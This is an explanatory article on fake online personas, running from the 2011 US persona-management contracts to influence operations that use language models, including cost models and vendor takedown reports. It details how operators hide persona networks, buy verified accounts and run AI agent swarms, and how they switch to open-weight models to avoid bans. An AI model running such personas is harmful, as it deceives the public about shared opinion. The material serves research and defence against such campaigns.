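# Fake online personas at scale: from the 2011 US persona-management contracts to language-model influence operations

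## Sockpuppets, persona management and the US contracts revealed in 2011

A sockpuppet is an online account that poses as an independent person but belongs to someone else, who usually runs several. Governments, companies and political campaigns have used sockpuppets to make an opinion look more popular than it is and to enter groups that would not admit them under their own names. SiliconANGLE (2011), a technology news site, noted that public relations firms had already been promoting products through invented people for some time. In February 2011, hackers published the emails of a small American security contractor. People reading them then found a public notice in which the US Air Force had asked for software to run several hundred fake personas at once.

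The emails and the notice are still among the clearest written accounts of what it took to run many fake personas by hand, before language models could do the writing. Neither contains evidence that such personas persuade anyone. Whether they do, and how much they cost to run, have remained open questions since.

Each sockpuppet has a persona, an invented identity with a name, biography, picture, history and writing style. Persona management means the software and procedures that let one operator run many personas without mixing them up or exposing the link between them. Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous grassroots support. It can use sockpuppets or real people paid to pose as volunteers. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it.

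A network of sockpuppets misleads readers about how many people hold an opinion. People, programs or both can run the accounts. A bot is any account that a program runs, and many bots deceive nobody, such as those that post earthquake alerts or football scores and are clearly labelled. A false name alone doesn't make an account a sockpuppet. A civil servant who criticises the ministry from one anonymous account is still one real person, and a reader who counts that account as one opinion is correct. Supporters who organise openly aren't sockpuppets either. When a union asks its members to send their representatives the same letter, the members are real people who chose to sign, and anyone can find out who asked them to.

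### The HBGary Federal leak

HBGary Federal sold IT security services to the US government. In a Financial Times story in early February 2011, the company's chief executive, Aaron Barr, said he had used social media to identify the leaders of Anonymous, a loose network of activist hackers. At the time, police were pursuing Anonymous over attacks on financial firms that had stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks. Barr was due to meet the FBI the following Monday.

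According to *Cascades* (2016), a teaching case study from the Open Technology Institute, Anonymous acted first, breaking in through a flaw in the company's website over the weekend of 5 and 6 February. The intruders cracked some weakly protected passwords and found that Barr, who administered the email system, had used the same simple one for several accounts. By Sunday evening they had tens of thousands of emails and documents. Greg Hoglund, co-founder of the sister company HBGary, told Krebs on Security (2011) that publication would probably cost his firm millions of dollars. Barr resigned on 28 February.

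The scandal was chiefly about plans to attack WikiLeaks and the critics of large American business interests, and the persona material was a side discovery. Boing Boing's *HBGary's high-volume astroturfing technology and the Feds who requested it* reproduced the main passages. SpyTalk (2011), an intelligence blog at The Washington Post, attributed at least one of them to Barr.

Much of the text deals with how to keep operators from forgetting which persona they are using. HBGary Federal's solution was to give each persona its own virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one) or USB stick, with the persona's accounts already set up and visual cues to remind the operator who they were supposed to be. The aim was "not to accidentally cross-contaminate personas during use".

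Because newly created accounts look suspicious, the company also proposed to keep a stock of accounts under nicknames and have software fill them with reposted articles and links. When an operator needed a persona with a real-sounding name, the persona would take over some of these accounts and their posting history. Reporters were most alarmed that an operator could make a persona seem to have attended a conference, by gaming location check-in services and using the conference's hashtags, and could have it introduce itself to important people there.

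The text leaves unclear how much of this existed. Barr's company described the virtual machines and USB sticks as something it had already built, and the stock of accounts as something it would build. None of the passages that Boing Boing printed identifies a persona that anyone used against a real audience. *Hacked Documents Show Chamber Engaged HBGary to Spy on Unions* (2011), published on the national security blog emptywheel, describes another proposal, to create a "fake insider persona" who would strike up communications with Change to Win, a coalition of American unions. That plan involved one invented person infiltrating an organisation rather than a crowd of fake accounts.

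Emails quoted in Techdirt's *More HBGary Federal Fallout* suggest that the Air Force's request for persona software surprised HBGary Federal. One employee circulated the notice with the comment "WTF Dude?", and another wondered whether it could be serious. These reactions cast some doubt on Boing Boing's guess that the company had developed its persona software in response to a government request.

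### What the Air Force asked for

On 22 June 2010, the contracting squadron at MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa, Florida, posted a "sources sought" notice titled "Persona Management Software". Agencies use such notices to find out who could supply something before they invite offers. The work was to take place at MacDill, in Kabul and in Baghdad.

The Air Force wanted licences for 50 users with ten personas each. *Revealed*, an early news report on the notice, put the total at 500 personas (Webster, 2011).

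The Air Force wanted each operator to be able to switch between ten personas from a single workstation. Each persona needed a background, a history and an online presence that made sense technically, culturally and geographically. An operator posing as a resident of Kandahar could be exposed by not knowing the weather there, so the software also had to show live local information, which The Washington Times (2011) took to mean the time, weather and news in the persona's supposed home.

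Most of the remaining items dealt with the traces that computers leave. A website can detect roughly where on the network its visitors are, so a few dozen operators on one military base would visibly be connecting from the same place. The Air Force therefore wanted a private network that changed the operators' visible addresses every day and mixed their traffic with that of outsiders. Daily changes work for someone who only reads a site, but they make a persona look odd, because ordinary people mostly connect from the same few places. The list therefore also included a way to give each persona a fixed address, so that it would seem to use the same computer every time.

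Rented servers, one in the United States and eight abroad, would let a persona appear to be in a plausible country. Operators would work in a disposable workspace that the system would delete after every session, along with any malicious software they had picked up. The Air Force's stated standard was that operators could work "without fear of being discovered by sophisticated adversaries", which suggests that it was thinking of technically skilled opponents as well as casual readers.

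Nothing on the list could write a post, so a person who knew the language, the place and the argument still had to write every message. Language models have since begun to take over this work.

### Who won the contract, and what Central Command wanted it for

Ntrepid won the military's persona-management contract, although retellings often say that HBGary Federal built the fake personas. HBGary Federal's name appeared on the procurement website in a list of interested vendors, and some reports called it a bidder on that basis. But companies could add themselves to the list, and could compete without appearing on it, as Commander Bill Speaks, a spokesman for US Central Command (Centcom), explained in Raw Story's *Military's persona software cost millions, used for classified social media activities* (2011). Ntrepid was not on the list, and its website at the time was a single page with no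 description.

The Air Force's notice makes this less mysterious than reporters found it. For every network item, the Air Force had named a product from Anonymizer, a privacy company, and asked for that "or equal". Ntrepid's chief technology officer, Lance Cottrell, had founded Anonymizer in 1995, and The Washington Times described Ntrepid as the company that marketed Anonymizer's best-known tool. The Air Force therefore seems to have had a fair idea of what it wanted and roughly which company it wanted it from.

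Speaks gave the value of the award as $2,760,000, and the Washington Times reported $2.7 million. *Persona Management Software* (Swartz, 2011), a request for the contract's records by the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz, provides evidence separate from the spokesman's statement, citing a contract number and an entry in the federal spending database. If the contract kept the quantities in the sources-sought notice, which an agency can change before signing, the price comes to $55,200 per operator, or $5,520 per persona, excluding wages.

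Webster feared that a few people could use the personas to create "the illusion of consensus", and most commentators in 2011 took the same view. The notice is consistent with that use but doesn't establish it, because it describes the equipment and not what the personas would say. The Washington Times, citing documents and US officials, described something closer to espionage. It reported that troops used false identities to get into chat rooms and bulletin boards where extremists talked, and in some cases to spread disinformation among groups such as al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Astroturfing and infiltration need much the same software, but only astroturfing needs large numbers of personas who appear to agree with one another. No public document from 2011 shows Centcom using the software in that way.

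Speaks told reporters that the contract supported classified activities outside the United States against "violent extremist ideology and enemy propaganda", that Centcom did not target American audiences, and that it kept these activities off sites owned by American companies. Propaganda Critic's *Operation Earnest Voice*, which draws on press reports from the time, lists the languages as Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and Pashto. Facebook told The Washington Times that false identities broke its rules.

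Outsiders could not check any of this. In *Online Personas and Congress*, emptywheel questioned the wording of Speaks's statements to SpyTalk. Speaks had first said that the software would "absolutely" not touch law-abiding Americans, then added that it was not directed at any Americans. The blog asked how an operator on an open forum would know who was reading. The objection is fair, because a promise not to target Americans does not rule out their seeing the messages. Isaac Porche, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, made a similar point to The Washington Times when he contrasted online messages with leaflets, which stay where the aircraft drops them.

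### Operation Earnest Voice

General James Mattis, then head of Centcom, described Operation Earnest Voice to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 1 March 2011, and his testimony is the best evidence on the operation. He said that it "synchronizes and oversees all of our Information Operations activities" (Mattis, 2011). It aimed to disrupt the recruitment and training of suicide bombers, deny adversaries safe havens, and counter extremist propaganda. Full funding would support "web engagement", among other things. Mattis did not mention fake personas or Ntrepid in that passage, though many accounts treat the operation and the Ntrepid contract as the same thing.

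The connection between the persona software and Earnest Voice is therefore an inference, though a decent one. Mattis placed all of Centcom's information operations under Earnest Voice, and The Washington Times reported that the software served information operations. If both statements are right, the software came under Earnest Voice, but that doesn't make Earnest Voice as a whole a sockpuppet programme. The Guardian, whose report of 17 March 2011 did most to spread the story, wrote only that the contract was thought to be part of the operation.

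Later writers dropped the hedge. *Operation Earnest Voice* (Mocek, 2013), a request for Centcom's records, describes the operation as "an astroturfing campaign" whose reported aim was to spread pro-American propaganda through sockpuppets. Centcom refused the request, saying the information was exempt from disclosure. The refusal doesn't show whether the operation was infiltration or astroturfing, because Centcom would presumably protect either kind of classified programme just as firmly.

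### The later American record

Better evidence of American sockpuppets in use came from the platforms more than a decade later. In August 2022 the network-analysis firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Unheard Voice*, a study of pro-Western accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed for covert activity. Some of the accounts and websites openly declared their ties to Centcom and other military commands, while others used invented personas. The researchers wrote in Lawfare, a national security publication, that because of the declared ties they at first took the network for the remains of an old military web programme.

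The covert accounts had little reach. Only 19 per cent of them had more than 1,000 followers, and the average tweet in the data drew 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Later that year Meta said that people associated with the US military were behind the part of the network on its platforms. Twitter and Meta are American companies, so whatever rule kept Centcom's personas off American-owned sites in 2011 evidently did not apply to everyone in the US military in later years. No public evidence connects these accounts to Ntrepid's software.

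In June 2024 Reuters reported a more troubling case, in which the US military used fake accounts posing as Filipinos from 2020 into 2021 to spread distrust of Sinovac, the Chinese Covid-19 vaccine that was then the main one available in the Philippines. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former military officials, and a senior defence official acknowledged that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine. The personas posed as members of the public who happened to agree, as critics had feared in 2011.

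In October 2024, The Intercept reported on a procurement wish list from Joint Special Operations Command, which runs some of the military's most secret missions. The command wanted technology to generate online personas that look like unique human beings but do not exist, with facial images, video and sound. Like the MacDill notice, the list is evidence of what a military office wanted to buy, and The Intercept did not report a purchase.

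## The case that language models make simulated grassroots support cheap

The Air Force's persona software left the writing of posts to its users, each of whom ran ten personas. Language models, programs that produce text in response to written instructions, can now write those posts. Some researchers conclude that one actor can simulate grassroots support far more cheaply than before, with more personas, in more languages and for longer. Their conclusion is well supported for the cost of writing, but the cost of a whole campaign is harder to estimate because every persona also needs an account, and platforms delete fake accounts.

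### The argument from the cost of writing

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory gave an early statement of the argument in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023). They start from the point that a campaign needs many speakers to look like public opinion. Each speaker also has to sound like a member of the community they claim to belong to, and some operations have come to light because a persona used the wrong slang.

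Convincing text for fake personas used to be expensive to produce, and operators who took shortcuts got caught. Between 2014 and 2016, political operatives often used bots to push topics, but the bots repeated identical text, which made the networks easy to spot. Some well-resourced state propagandists then switched to more developed personas run by people. Long articles were even harder to produce. Russian military intelligence ran a news site about Syria with invented journalists, but the scheme collapsed after its operators began copying one journalist's work under another's name and an editor noticed. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, later hired real freelancers who didn't know whom they were working for. Some of them investigated their employer and exposed it.

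A language model can produce any number of differently worded posts that push the same message. Goldstein and colleagues cite some evidence that such text passes as human, even when it comes from models far weaker than current ones. In one field experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half of them written by students and half by GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020. On some topics the legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often, and on others the response rates were indistinguishable. A medical student also submitted comments written by the older GPT-2 to a public consultation on Medicaid in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people.

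If writing becomes cheap, more actors will find campaigns worth running, and firms that sell influence to paying clients will gain an advantage over those that still employ writers. Models could, in the report's words, "allow even small groups to make themselves look much larger online". Goldstein and colleagues called their task inherently speculative. They also listed what a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that the text affects. Cheaper writing does not help a propagandist distribute the text or make it affect an audience.

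### When a machine's draft is cheaper than a person's

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, put numbers on the writing. In the main version of the model, a language model drafts posts and a person checks each one before it goes out. Suppose a writer earns *w* an hour and produces *L* posts in that time, so that a post costs *w/L*. If checking a draft is *α* times as fast as writing a post, and generating the draft costs *c*, then each draft costs *w/(αL) + c*. If only a fraction *p* of the drafts are usable, the operator pays for 1/*p* drafts per published post. The machine is therefore cheaper whenever

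(*w/(αL) + c*) / *p* < *w/L*.

In an example with invented numbers, a writer earns $10 an hour and produces five posts an hour, so each post costs $2.00. If a language model writes the drafts and the writer checks them five times as fast, each draft costs $0.40 in labour plus $0.01 for generation. A published post then costs $1.64 if a quarter of the drafts are usable, and about $0.46 if 90 per cent are. Using the model saves money as long as more than about 21 per cent of the drafts are usable.

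Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from press reports on Russian operations, then ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random. On average, a model broke even when 25 per cent of its drafts were usable, with a 95 per cent range of 12 to 51 per cent. A model whose drafts were usable three-quarters of the time cut the cost of content by about two-thirds, or roughly $3 million over ten million posts. The saving could be anywhere from $430,000 to $9.4 million, so the finding that a model saves money is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Most of the uncertainty about the break-even point comes from the speed of checking drafts, which Musser had to estimate from studies of programmers using code-completion tools.

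Operators may no longer need a person to check the model's posts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes a late-2025 test in which NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga connected a language model and an image generator to fake accounts on seven platforms. After the initial set-up, the system wrote posts, illustrated them with a consistent invented character, published them and logged the results without human intervention. The posts were non-political, so the test shows that the system can run unattended but not how well it would argue a cause. Without a checker, the only running cost of the text is generating it, which Musser estimated in 2023 at $0.0006 to $0.024 a post.

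Musser also asked whether AI companies could make such campaigns expensive again. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and ban the operator, who then loses perhaps half an hour to two hours getting back in. But bans can add to an operator's costs only until the next-best option becomes cheaper. In the illustration above, if the only alternative to a 90 per cent reliable model is a human writer, bans can add up to $1.54 a post before the operator gives up on the model. If the operator can instead download an open-weight model that is nine-tenths as reliable, and run it where its developer can't monitor it, a post from that model costs about $0.51. Bans on the better model can then add only about five cents a post. In Musser's own estimates, monitoring could cost a ten-million-post campaign up to about $3.5 million if the fallback was human writers, but under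 $250,000 if it was a slightly worse open model.

### From writing posts to running the personas

Writing was never the only labour. An operator also has to keep the personas apart, and a person can keep track of only so many. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that software can now take over this work too. Their subject is the AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, and they define a malicious swarm as a set of such agents that

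- keep persistent identities and memories,
- pursue shared aims while varying their tone and content,
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond,
- need little human oversight, and
- can work across several platforms.

A single adversary could then operate thousands of personas. The agents could map a social network, find the communities most open to a message and phrase it in each community's own terms. They could test many versions of a post and spread whichever did best. Because they run continuously, they could stay in a community for years and gradually change how its members talk.

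Schroeder and colleagues emphasize fabricated consensus above other harms. People treat the apparent views of their peers as evidence, which is reasonable if those peers formed their views independently. A swarm's agents are not independent, because one controller decides what views they all express. Older bot networks also tried to fake consensus, but their repetitive messages gave them away. A swarm could spread the same view in groups that otherwise disagree, making it look like common ground.

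Schroeder and colleagues present these claims as conditional, and most of their sentences about swarms use "could" or "may". In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, a study of small models, Olejnik (2025) fairly describes the swarm paper as a conceptual model of risk without an architecture or measurements. Schroeder and colleagues' paper sets out what an operator could combine but doesn't provide evidence that anyone has done so.

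### How operators have built their campaigns

Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In spring 2025 it described a commercial service in which Claude decided when each of about 100 personas should act, a job that human operators did in the persona management of 2011. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers nine more influence operations. In a Malaysian case, the platform had about 1,000 accounts. A pro-government operator in Kenya, preparing for the 2027 election, produced "grassroots" tweets in batches of 50.

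The most detailed commercial case is a French advertising agency, LKM Company, which ran about 70 fake local news sites. The sites were false fronts, invented institutions that hide where a message comes from. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments. The agency's software sent Claude the same instructions every time, with exact character limits and three or four internal links per article, and published the results automatically. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and sometimes rewrote one news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic found no single ideology behind the network and concluded that it served whoever was paying.

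One agency maintained 70 outlets in many languages, which is consistent with the cost argument. Although the text varied, investigators could link all the sites to one operator because the agency had registered them within ten weeks and hosted them together.

In other cases, operators stored the campaign's doctrine, banned words and approved sources in files that the model read at the start of each session. Some reused these files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Staff who worked from the same files did not need to coordinate or even know each other. One operator was preparing a course to teach the method. In several cases, though, people still edited what Claude produced, which is closer to Musser's drafter and checker than to a swarm.

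Anthropic's report is good evidence that people have built such systems, but it is a weak basis for estimating how many have. Anthropic sees only its own users, so the report leaves out operators who run open-weight models themselves. The company also says it chose the most notable and novel cases.

A New York Times report of September 2026 fills some of that gap. According to the summary in *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), Iran, China and two Israeli companies had used agents running on openly available Chinese models to create accounts, post and coordinate across Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. US officials and security researchers made the claims about Iran and China. They described Iranian personas posing as Americans in large cities, but said little about China except that it had experimented with the same approach.

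The evidence is stronger for one of the Israeli cases. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to control thousands of accounts that responded to posts about Israel's coming election. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, acknowledged the activity and called it a safety experiment. Meta said it had detected and removed most of the accounts. The accounts closely resemble the swarm Schroeder and colleagues described, although nothing in the summary shows that they kept long-term memories or adapted as they went.

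Renée DiResta, a co-author of the 2023 report with Goldstein, returned to the subject in October 2026 with *Production, Persuasion, and Power*. The article opens with Iranian propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

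### What a persona costs besides its text

Most platforms require new users to enter a code sent to a phone number. Vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these verifications, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices daily for more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a verification in the year to July 2025 cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. It cost $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo identification. Prices also vary by platform, from about $0.10 on X and Instagram to $0.89 on Telegram and $1.02 on WhatsApp.

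When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large vendor and more than 90 per cent of the time with another. If a buyer pays $0.26 per attempt and gets no refund for failures, a working account costs between about $0.29 and $1.24. The table compares this with the cost of 100 posts, using the invented wages from the earlier illustration and, in the last row, Musser's lowest generation cost.

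| Who writes the 100 posts | Cost of text | Cost of account | Account's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | $200 | $0.29–1.24 | under 1% |
| A model, with a person checking (90% usable) | $46 | $0.29–1.24 | 1–3% |
| A model alone, at $0.01 a post | $1.00 | $0.29–1.24 | 22–55% |
| A model alone, at $0.0006 a post | $0.06 | $0.29–1.24 | 83–95% |

Once text is nearly free, most of an operator's spending goes on accounts, especially if the platform deletes them after a few posts. But the total cost has fallen to a dollar or two per account. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs of verification were "absolutely trivial". An operator could buy 1,000 American accounts for between $290 and $1,240.

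Even these figures may be too high, because one phone number can often support several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) model the saving in *Identity Amortization*. If a number costs *K* and serves *m* accounts, and each account costs a further *c*, the operator pays *K/m + c* per account rather than *K + c*. Using published verification prices, they calculate that estimates based on one number per account overstate the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They recommend that platforms limit how many accounts a number can verify, which would raise costs for someone running hundreds of accounts but not for an ordinary user.

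Ready-made accounts are even cheaper. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found Instagram and X accounts on sale for about one euro cent each, and accounts on the Russian network VKontakte for about 72 cents. These are mostly crude accounts used to sell likes and follows, and they often don't last. The researchers bought engagement from some 30,000 of them, and five weeks later X had removed 82 per cent of those on its platform, Facebook 39 per cent and TikTok 4 per cent.

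An operator can replace a deleted account for pennies, but loses its followers and history. A convincing persona also still needs a plausible internet address and months of ordinary-looking activity, as it did in 2011. Vendors sell help with both, but the Cambridge index covers only the price of verification. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also found that accounts already set up to buy advertising cost far more than ordinary ones, which suggests that a platform's trust has a market value. Musser noted that maintaining a large stock of accounts often costs more than producing the content. Since opening an account costs so little, most of that expense must come from keeping accounts active and believable. Agents can do some of this work, but they can't make an account age faster.

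### Small models and company bans

Controlling misuse through AI companies depends on operators needing those companies' models. Olejnik tested whether they do, using four models small enough to run on consumer hardware, three of them open-weight. Each model played eight political personas, such as a sarcastic and aggressive member of the far right, in 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The persona replied to the original post in half the runs and argued with the comment the poster had found most convincing in the other half. Another run of a small model then scored all 11,520 replies for how well they matched the persona's style, tone and politics.

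The small models kept to their personas, and the description of the persona mattered more than the choice of model. When the models had to argue with someone, they kept more firmly to the persona's ideology and produced more extreme content. An operator banned by one company could therefore move the same personas to a downloaded model with little loss in quality, which supports Musser's assumption about this fallback.

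The experiment is limited because no person rated the replies, and the model that judged them was a version of one of the models being tested. Each reply was also a single turn, so Olejnik measured consistency across topics rather than over time. A persona in a real operation would have to keep details such as its job and children consistent for months.

Olejnik's 2025 statement that no state had been confirmed using a company-hosted model in a significant operation no longer holds. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a Russian state-directed operation in the Central African Republic had used Claude to write scripts and posts and to score its staff. Olejnik had also reasoned that covert operators would avoid hosted models because the company could discover them, but Musser had suggested that propagandists might choose a convenient tool over the cheapest one. Company bans will therefore keep catching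 operators for as long as hosted models are easier to use.

The consistency of these personas could also help expose them. People lose interest, change their tone depending on who they are talking to, and sometimes agree with opponents. Olejnik proposes that defenders look for accounts whose style and politics stay too constant across very different conversations. The idea is plausible but untested on real accounts. Some human partisans are also monotonous, and an operator who knew about the test could instruct the model to be less predictable.

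## The case that audiences, not writing, are the limit

Text that is easy to produce helps a campaign only if people read it. A new account on X has no followers, so its posts reach almost nobody, however well written they are. People who doubt that language models will make simulated grassroots support much more effective start from this point. Goldstein and colleagues themselves listed distribution and a receptive audience among the things a propagandist needs.

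Cheaper text doesn't give people more time to read. Text has also become cheaper for everyone else who wants attention, from advertisers to genuine campaigners, so a propagandist with a thousand articulate personas faces more competition. What people see depends largely on whom they follow and what a platform's ranking software promotes, often because others have already responded to it. Gaining followers takes months or years. Readers also tend to trust a friend or a familiar newspaper more than a stranger. If a campaign lacks followers and trust, free writing saves it money but leaves it about as obscure as before. This argument is compatible with every figure in Musser's cost model.

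OpenAI, which has an unusually close view of such campaigns, comes close to endorsing this view. Its February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, compared several scams and influence operations that all used AI-generated content but had very different results. It concluded that the AI content "does not appear to have been the decisive factor" and that the popularity of the accounts that posted it mattered more.

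### How the Breakout Scale works

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. "Breakout" happens when content passes from an operation's own accounts to people who have nothing to do with it. The six categories are:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
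2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without breaking out on any of them.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

The scale measures how far a message spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. A false story that a newspaper prints belongs in Category Four even if no reader believes it, while a message that changes the minds of forty people in one Facebook group belongs in Category One. A higher category also doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience, because a small regional news site counts as media and an X account with half a million followers doesn't.

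### Seven tweets from one prompt

The case that OpenAI named "Fish Food" comes closest to a natural experiment on the sceptics' claim. It involved ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The main user generated batches of short English comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram from accounts with no declared connection to Rybar.

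A model wrote seven tweets in response to one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-seen tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and had more than 150,000 views. The least-seen came from an account with 827 followers and had 57 views, a difference of at least 2,600 times.

This is good evidence that fluent text does not attract an audience by itself. The larger account had roughly 725 times as many followers, which would account for most of the gap if views rose in proportion to followers. The remaining factor of three or four could come from timing, reposts or wording.

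But nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random. The six texts differed, and the operator may have given the best one to the biggest account. The batch contained no human-written tweets, so the comparison can't show whether a model's text does better or worse than a person's. Some of the followers and views may have been fake. The comparison also starts after the large account gained its followers, and a model that wrote good posts every day for two years might help a small account become a large one.

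OpenAI could not establish how the text got from the ChatGPT user to the accounts, some of which also appeared to post material from elsewhere. The large account's owner may have lent or sold access to an existing audience. Rybar's list of services, which the same user asked ChatGPT to translate, included paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers, which suggests that Rybar understood the value of such access. The user also drafted plans for campaigns in Africa, with local agents and large events, and budgeted up to $600,000 a year for the most ambitious. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these plans.

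### The ratings

The table gives the ratings from OpenAI's February report, its June report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and Anthropic's September report.

| Operation | Rated by | Category | Furthest spread found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | 4 | FM radio and local news outlets |
| "Trolling Stone", defending an alleged cult leader held in Argentina | OpenAI | 4 (low end) | Regional news sites |
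| "No Bell", pro-Russian articles for African readers | OpenAI | 4 (low end) | African news sites |
| "Fish Food" | OpenAI | 3 (top end) | Many accounts on X and Telegram |
| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Anthropic | 3 | Sympathetic channels on several platforms |
| Fake news for the Awami League, Bangladesh | Anthropic | 3 | Channels on several platforms |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to UAE officials | Anthropic | 3 | Several platforms |
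| LKM Company's fake local news sites | Anthropic | 2 | Its own sites and accounts |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | 2 | Its own accounts on several platforms |
| Network aligned with the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Anthropic | 2 | Its own media and accounts |
| Kenyan "grassroots" tweets | Anthropic | 1 | One platform |
| "Tech and Tariffs", from China | OpenAI | 1 | X only |

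All three operations in Category Four reached it through outlets that already had readers or listeners. This is partly true by definition, since Category Four requires media coverage. Stronger evidence comes from operations that used both their own social media accounts and established outlets. In "Trolling Stone", fake accounts mostly commented on articles the operation had produced, and its typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions, but its articles appeared on regional Argentine news sites. "No Bell" had one Facebook page with about 3,000 followers and three with almost none, but African news websites carried its articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles credited to Godsin and no credible evidence that he exists.

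Small differences between ratings mean little. Anthropic put the one-person Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, although it reported no evidence that the operation's videos reached anyone beyond the channels that carried them. It put the MEK network, which had television and satellite radio, in Category Two.

In the one case of nine that Anthropic left unrated, staff and contractors working for Russian state media used Claude to draft articles, captions and voiceover scripts. One of the resulting Telegram posts drew about 2,000 views, and other text went out on air. These outlets already had an audience, so any extra material they produced could reach people. If the sceptics are right, making text easier to produce should help organisations like these far more than it helps someone starting with new accounts.

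### A campaign with staff but no viewers

The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi is a harder test, because its operators had plenty of labour. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

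According to the user's reports, the campaign was part of a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. The reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere, thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics. The teams also used open-weight models, including Chinese ones, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm all of this but found online activity that matched several of the claims, including a rare hashtag calling Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont".

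Almost nobody saw the posts OpenAI found. The most-viewed image on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and posts on X typically drew no response. In November the operators apparently switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag, but the better Japanese evidently didn't win them an audience. One YouTube channel posted the same video under both versions, and no copy had more than four views by the end of the month.

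The wider programme did little better by its own figures. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, under 0.3 per cent, received over 300 shares or comments, and some of those responses may have come from the programme's own accounts.

But the audience's indifference is only one possible explanation. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so many posts may have disappeared before anyone saw them, and OpenAI could count only what was left.

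Some of the programme's other tactics didn't need an audience, and for operations of this kind a low view count is a poor measure of harm. Operators claimed to have provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI couldn't verify the complaints, but it found that X had restricted his account and that impostors filled the search results for his name. The user also described dissidents who posted less or gave up after harassment.

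### False fronts

The strongest evidence that an AI-assisted operation can reach the public came in October 2026, with OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. OpenAI put a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", in Category Five, the highest rating it had given, and an Iranian operation in Category Four.

The Dark Clark operation ran the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform in Latin America, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora. It recruited local people who apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing they worked for Russians. The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, but it also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

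Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reported that the operation circulated fake audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released another fake clip, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim. Official denials and fact-checks show that a story has spread, but they also correct it, and they don't show how many people believed it.

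The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They did use it for some forged "leaked" documents. The centre's unwitting staff produced most of its research themselves. Dark Clark therefore disproves the claim that operations using AI never reach the public, but it doesn't show that this one did so because AI made writing easier.

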